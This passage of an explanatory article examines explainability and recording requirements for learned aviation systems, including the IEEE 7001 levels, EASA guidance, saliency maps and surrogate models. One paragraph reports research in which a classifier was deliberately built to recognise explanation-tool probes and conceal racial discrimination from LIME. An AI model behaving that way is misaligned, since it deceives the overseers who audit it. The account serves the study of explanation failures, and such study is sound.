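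The amount of recorded data depends heavily on the sensor. A network with seven numerical inputs and five output scores, recorded once a second at four bytes per number, produces about 170 kB an hour. Two cameras that each take eight 2-megapixel colour images a second produce about 350 GB an hour without compression. The developer could keep all the numbers but only the last ten minutes of images, which would require 58 GB. Compressing the images would save space, but the network might respond differently to a compressed image, so the recorder should also store the network's original outputs.

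Intermediate results are especially valuable to investigators. In Tempe, the NTSB used them to determine why Uber's software had failed to predict the pedestrian's path. If the car had recorded only its braking commands, investigators would have known that it reacted too late but not why.

### The transparency levels of IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, gives developers a separate transparency scale, from 0 to 5, for each of five groups: users, the public and bystanders, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A system can therefore score high for investigators and low for users.

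The levels for users can be compared with EASA's guidance, although the match is only approximate:

| Level | What the user gets | Closest idea in Issue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None |
| 1 | Written information on how the system works and what to expect | Latent explainability |
| 2 | Interactive training | Latent explainability |
| 3 | A brief answer to "why did you just do that?" | Explanation on request |
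| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if...?" | None |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the situation | Detail that adapts to context |

For investigators, the levels progress from basic records of events towards records of the system's decisions and the reasons for them.

The standard lets a buyer specify a level and an assessor check whether a product meets it, but it doesn't set the level a product needs. A higher level is not always better. A continuous explanation could distract a pilot during a resolution advisory, whereas interactive training would help without taking up the pilot's time during the advisory. Level 4 would also be most useful in training, when pilots have time to explore unusual encounters.

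### A ladder of explanation for one turn

Suppose an airliner flying at 250 knots has a learned system that detects traffic with a camera and can turn the aircraft while the pilots watch. A light aircraft without a transponder is coming towards it at 110 knots, 3 nautical miles away and at the same altitude. They will meet in 30 seconds and pass only 200 metres apart, with the light aircraft on the left. The system starts a 20° turn to the right. It could explain this turn in five steps, each of which goes deeper than the one before:

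| Step | Explanation of this turn |
|---|---|
| Status and limits | "Camera working, conditions within limits" |
| Intended action | "Turning right 20°" |
| Reason | "Aircraft ahead, passing within 200 m in 30 seconds" |
| Rejected alternatives | "Left turn would pass at about 900 m instead of 1,300 m" |
| Evidence about the internals | Which pixels led the network to report an aircraft, and which changes in the image would have made it miss the aircraft |

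Jose and colleagues follow the human-factors researcher Endsley in treating transparency and explainability as two separate ways to support a supervisor. In the example, status and intended action count as transparency, while the other three steps are explanations in the narrower sense.

The next table shows who needs each step and where the need comes from. "Rule" means an existing aviation requirement, and "guidance" means EASA's Issue 2. "Inference" means the need follows from the audience's task, though neither source states it.

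| Step | Pilot | Airline | Certifier | Investigator | Other traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status and limits | Rule | Guidance | Rule | Guidance | – |
| Intended action | Guidance | Guidance | Rule | Guidance | Inference |
| Reason | Guidance | Inference | Guidance | Guidance | – |
| Rejected alternatives | Inference, if there is time | – | Inference | Inference | – |
| Evidence about the internals | – | – | Guidance | Inference | – |

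CS 25.1302, EASA's specification for cockpit design on large aeroplanes, covers how the cockpit presents information to the pilot, and its accompanying material covers when to show what a system is doing. EASA's guidance for AI adds warnings about conditions that are unsafe for the learned component. The rules certifiers apply concern what the system does and the conditions in which it must work, whether or not it can provide explanations.

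Large aeroplanes already have to carry crash-protected flight recorders, but the duty to record a learned system's inputs and outputs so far appears only in guidance. Investigators could rerun the network on the recorded inputs to study its internals if the developer has kept the exact version that was on the aircraft.

The pilot of the light aircraft only needs to know what the airliner is going to do. TCAS already exchanges messages between equipped aircraft for this purpose, but an aircraft without the equipment can't receive them. Its pilot has to judge what the airliner intends from how it moves, so an early, obvious turn helps more than a late or gradual one.

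NPA 2025-07 may make some of this guidance more formal. Halldale lists explainability among the main elements of the proposed framework. Until then, an airline that wants more explanation than the existing rules require can write that into its contract with the supplier.

### Can an authority certify a system without an explanation?

The basic European requirement, as Vidot and colleagues summarise it, is that a system must safely perform its intended function in all foreseeable conditions. Because engineers cannot trace a network's parameters to requirements, the researchers suggest that authorities may ask for explainability where safety requires extra confidence. The researchers also expect that a pilot might want a justification before acting on the system's advice.

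*Explainable AI* (2026) compares explaining a model to inspecting a structure, because an explanation can show why the model behaves as it does, not only how well it did in past tests. According to the paper, this is especially important for rare failures, which may start with small signs.

*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes an experiment in which explanations helped people recognise a flawed classifier. The researchers deliberately trained it to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which the wolves stood in snow, so it learned to recognise the snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw some of its results, 10 trusted it. After they saw which parts of the images it had used, only 3 still did. An aircraft detector could make a similar mistake by relying on the sky around an aircraft, and its test scores would not reveal the problem if the test images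 had the same flaw as the training images.

The opposing view is that an authority needs to know only what the system does. *Explainable AI* acknowledges that a perfect model would need no explanation because it would never fail. Nobody has a perfect model, but this view still has some merit for small networks. Bak and Tran found collisions in the ACAS Xu networks without explaining how the networks worked. If they had instead proved every encounter safe, a poor explanation of the networks would not have made those encounters more dangerous.

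EASA's draft of Issue 3 may give this view some support. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, reports that EASA uses the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. The developer can show that an output occurred in conditions the system was built to handle, instead of showing which rule produced it. According to the post, EASA also accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour and aims to keep the remaining uncertainty within limits.

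The disagreement depends largely on whether engineers have listed every property that matters. The monitor in the F-16 barrier-function tests, for example, had no limit on loss of speed. An explanation can reveal a missing property, for instance by showing that a detector relies on snow. The engineers can then write down the property and test it directly.

Explanation therefore adds less for a network with a few well-defined inputs than for a camera detector, whose correct behaviour is much harder to specify. It cannot replace testing in either case. EASA takes a similar position in Issue 2. It says explainability is impractical without confidence from learning assurance, but accepts that learning assurance may not show enough of a complex model's inner design.

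### How an explanation can be wrong

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that seem to have influenced a network's output. One common method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly:

M = |∂S / ∂x|

Here S is the network's score for "aircraft", x is the brightness of a pixel, and M is that pixel's importance on the map.

This can miss the real reason for a detection. Suppose a detector's score depends on how clearly it can see a wing, w, and a tail, t:

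S = min(1, w + t)

If the wing and tail are both fully visible, w and t are 1 and the score is at its maximum of 1. A slight change in either doesn't affect the score, so the map gives both an importance of zero. Yet the score would fall to zero if both disappeared. An engineer who relied on the map could wrongly conclude that the detector uses neither.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several ways of making these maps. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. A map that reflects the network's learning should then change completely. Some methods passed, but others, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that looked much the same. Those maps mostly traced edges in the image. They would look convincing in a certification report because people expect a detector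 to respond to an aircraft's outline.

A surrogate model imitates the network but is simpler and easier to understand. It may be accurate in some situations and wrong in others. The two-unit network from the earlier example scores a turn as m = max(0, 2 − d) − 2 × max(0, d − 1), where d is the distance to the intruder in kilometres. At distances up to 1 km, the surrogate m = 2 − d matches the network exactly. But the surrogate recommends a turn at any distance below 2 km, while the network recommends one only below 1.33 km. An engineer who trusted the surrogate would wrongly expect the network to recommend a turn at 1.5 km.

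A surrogate can also hide what a network does in normal use. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built a classifier for criminal-justice data that discriminated by race. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a decision by altering the input many times and fitting a simple model to the results. The altered records looked different from real ones, so the classifier could recognise them and use an unrelated feature instead of race. LIME then reported that feature as the reason for the decision.

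The researchers designed this classifier to deceive, which an aircraft manufacturer would have little reason to do. But unrealistic inputs can also mislead engineers by accident. If engineers vary an intruder's speed, heading and climb rate independently, they may create encounters that no aircraft could fly, and the explanation may describe how the network behaves only in those encounters.

### Checking whether an explanation is correct

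Vidot and colleagues include accuracy among four principles of explainable AI, meaning that an explanation should represent how the algorithm actually produced its output. There are several ways to test this, and each catches different errors:

- **Randomise the network.** If the explanation hardly changes, it does not describe what the network learned.
- **Remove the supposed cause.** Cover the highlighted pixels and compare the effect with covering the same number of random pixels. If the score falls no further, those pixels were probably not the reason. The covered image may itself be unlike anything in the training data, so the result needs careful interpretation.
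- **Plant a known cause.** Train a test network to rely on something specific, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with snow, and check whether the method finds it.
- **Measure the agreement.** Compare a surrogate with the network throughout the range where people will use it. In the example above, they agree at every distance up to 1.2 km, but only over 67% of the range up to 2 km.

*Explainable AI* also proposes comparing explanations with physical laws and expert knowledge. For collision avoidance, an engineer could mirror an encounter from left to right. The recommended turn and the importance assigned to each input should then mirror too, unless the designers deliberately preferred one side. However, an explanation can make physical sense and still misrepresent what the network did.

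Explanations of the encounter are easier to check than explanations of the network. For example, engineers can use a simulation to check the claim that a left turn would pass 400 metres closer to the other craft. If the claim is true, it justifies turning right, but the network may have chosen that turn for another reason.

A justification calculated separately by another program is often enough for a pilot, who needs to know whether the turn is safe. A certifier also needs to know whether the network will choose well next time, and such a justification gives little evidence of that. EASA's single sentence on validity does not distinguish between these two needs. A developer should state which kind of explanation each audience receives and test it accordingly.

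Engineers sometimes replace a detailed simulation, for example of an aircraft's structure, with a learned model that needs less computation. EASA already asks developers who do this to document the accuracy of the original simulation and the extra uncertainty from using a substitute. It would be reasonable to ask for the same documentation when a developer uses a surrogate to explain a network.

### Do users need less explanation as the machine does more?

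EASA's guidance only partly supports the idea that, as a system gains authority, users need less explanation because they make fewer of the decisions, while records and technical explanations become more important.

| Level | What Issue 2 expects the user to need |
|---|---|
| 1A | Nothing beyond existing cockpit design rules |
| 1B | Enough explanation to use the system's advice in a decision |
| 2A | Feedback on the system's decisions and actions, with explanations that help users reach their own goal |
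| 2B | The same, and enough to negotiate a shared approach |
| 3A | Enough to decide whether to override the system |
| 3B | Nothing, because there is no user |

Users generally need more explanation as the machine's authority grows, and the need ends only when the system has no user. A remote operator at Level 3A may need the most explanation because they have not been following the flight. EASA expects the way people work with the system to change most at this level.

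This pattern may not hold when time is short. If a drone has to turn within two seconds, a remote operator cannot use an explanation before the turn at any level. The explanation becomes useful afterwards, when the operator decides whether to continue the flight.

The blog post by mefby reports that EASA's 2026 draft has two forms of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person steps in only after an alert, while in delegated oversight, a separate system does the monitoring. That system would need precise data on limits and intended actions, and could not use a prose explanation written for a pilot.

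Issue 2 links the need for technical explanation mainly to the assurance level, so a display that helps airline pilots see traffic could need more explanation than a fully autonomous drone over an empty quarry. The need grows with the system's authority only where removing the person also raises the assurance level.

For systems that work with a person, EASA suggests that investigators may need voice recordings or images of what the user did at the controls to find out whether communication broke down. Without a user, there are no such interactions to record, so the technical records become more important.
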